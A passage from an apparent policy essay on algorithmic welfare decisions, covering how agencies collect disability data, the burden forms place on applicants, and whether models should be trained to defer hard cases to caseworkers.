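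Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to get such data. Asking people probably gives the most accurate answers but leaves the most gaps, because many people won't share sensitive facts. Staff can instead assign people to groups, or software can infer the groups from other data. Both methods fill more fields, but with less accurate information and often without the person's knowledge. They are particularly unsuitable for disability, because a clerk can't see epilepsy or depression, and software that infers a condition correctly may reveal something the person wanted to keep private.

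#### Why disability is hard to record

Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) argues that more disability data may not make models fairer. Under the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, disability arises when a long-term impairment meets barriers around a person. A wheelchair user may be unable to get into one benefits office but have no difficulty at another, so a single database entry can't describe both situations. Disabled people also differ greatly from one another, and a model may treat a small group as outliers even if the training data include it.

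Disclosure has risks too. A rare condition combined with a migration background can identify someone in a dataset that contains no names. If an essential service demands information it doesn't need, people have no real choice about giving it. The essay therefore defends a right not to disclose.

These arguments are strong against building large stores of diagnoses to train models, but weaker against asking people what they need for the decision at hand. An agency that plans to demand documents can ask whether the person can open letters, travel or use a phone, without recording a diagnosis. This resembles an alternative the essay mentions, adapting systems to individuals instead of classifying them.

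#### The work of fitting the form

More questions also mean more work for applicants. Kuseyri describes a woman called Indra, who was eligible for a local tax waiver in Rotterdam. She waited a week to submit her completed form because her rent had not yet left her account and she feared her balance would look too high. Kuseyri compares this to data cleaning, in which researchers remove confusing entries before they analyse a dataset.

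Indra's application gave a fair picture of her finances because she had the time and confidence to plan it. Someone in crisis may submit whatever they have on the day, or nothing. Adding fields to a form can therefore mean that people who already cope well with forms end up with the fullest and tidiest records. Two stories from an adviser's work can't show how common this is, but they show that a complete form can hide a lot of effort and fear.

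Agencies can limit intrusion by collecting sensitive data only for audits. They could use a voluntary survey, kept apart from claim files, to check whether a model treats disabled people differently, without requiring every claimant to disclose a condition. People with the most to fear from disclosure might still decline to take part.

### The dispute over training models to defer

Supporters of training models to defer can argue that a model that must score everyone will give a low score to a person in crisis whose file is nearly empty, and staff may never look at the case. If the model defers, somebody has a reason to ask about that person. Allegheny's call workers showed that people with other sources of information can identify cases that look safe because of false data.

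Unlike a fixed rule, such as requiring 90 days of history, a trained model can also learn from past cases which combinations of entries reviewers judge better than it does. It can then refer those cases to reviewers, so that scarce staff time is spent on them. An agency can count the people its model couldn't handle and use that count as evidence for hiring more caseworkers or improving its records.

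Opponents can value human review and still object to training a model to decide who gets it. The model learns from how well reviewers performed when the agency collected its data. If caseloads later double, reviewers may perform worse, but the model will keep sending them cases as before. Unrecorded outcomes and false zeros also limit it, as they do any model trained on the same files.

A fixed rule is also easier to challenge. An adviser can check whether a client has 90 days of history in the county's data, but may be unable to work out why a trained model kept the case. Once the hardest cases have gone to a slower service, the automated part will look fast and accurate, and managers will have less reason to notice the people still waiting.

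Much of this dispute depends on how many people complete the review. In a hypothetical group of 100 eligible people with thin records, the model alone would approve 70, while caseworkers would approve 90% of those who reach them. If 5 people drop out while waiting, about 86 get help, so deferral is clearly better than using the model alone. If 25 drop out, only about 68 get help, and the model would have served the group slightly better despite being less accurate.

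Interim help changes this calculation because a person who already has the money or a bed for the night can't lose it by giving up on a queue, unless the agency withdraws it over a missed call.
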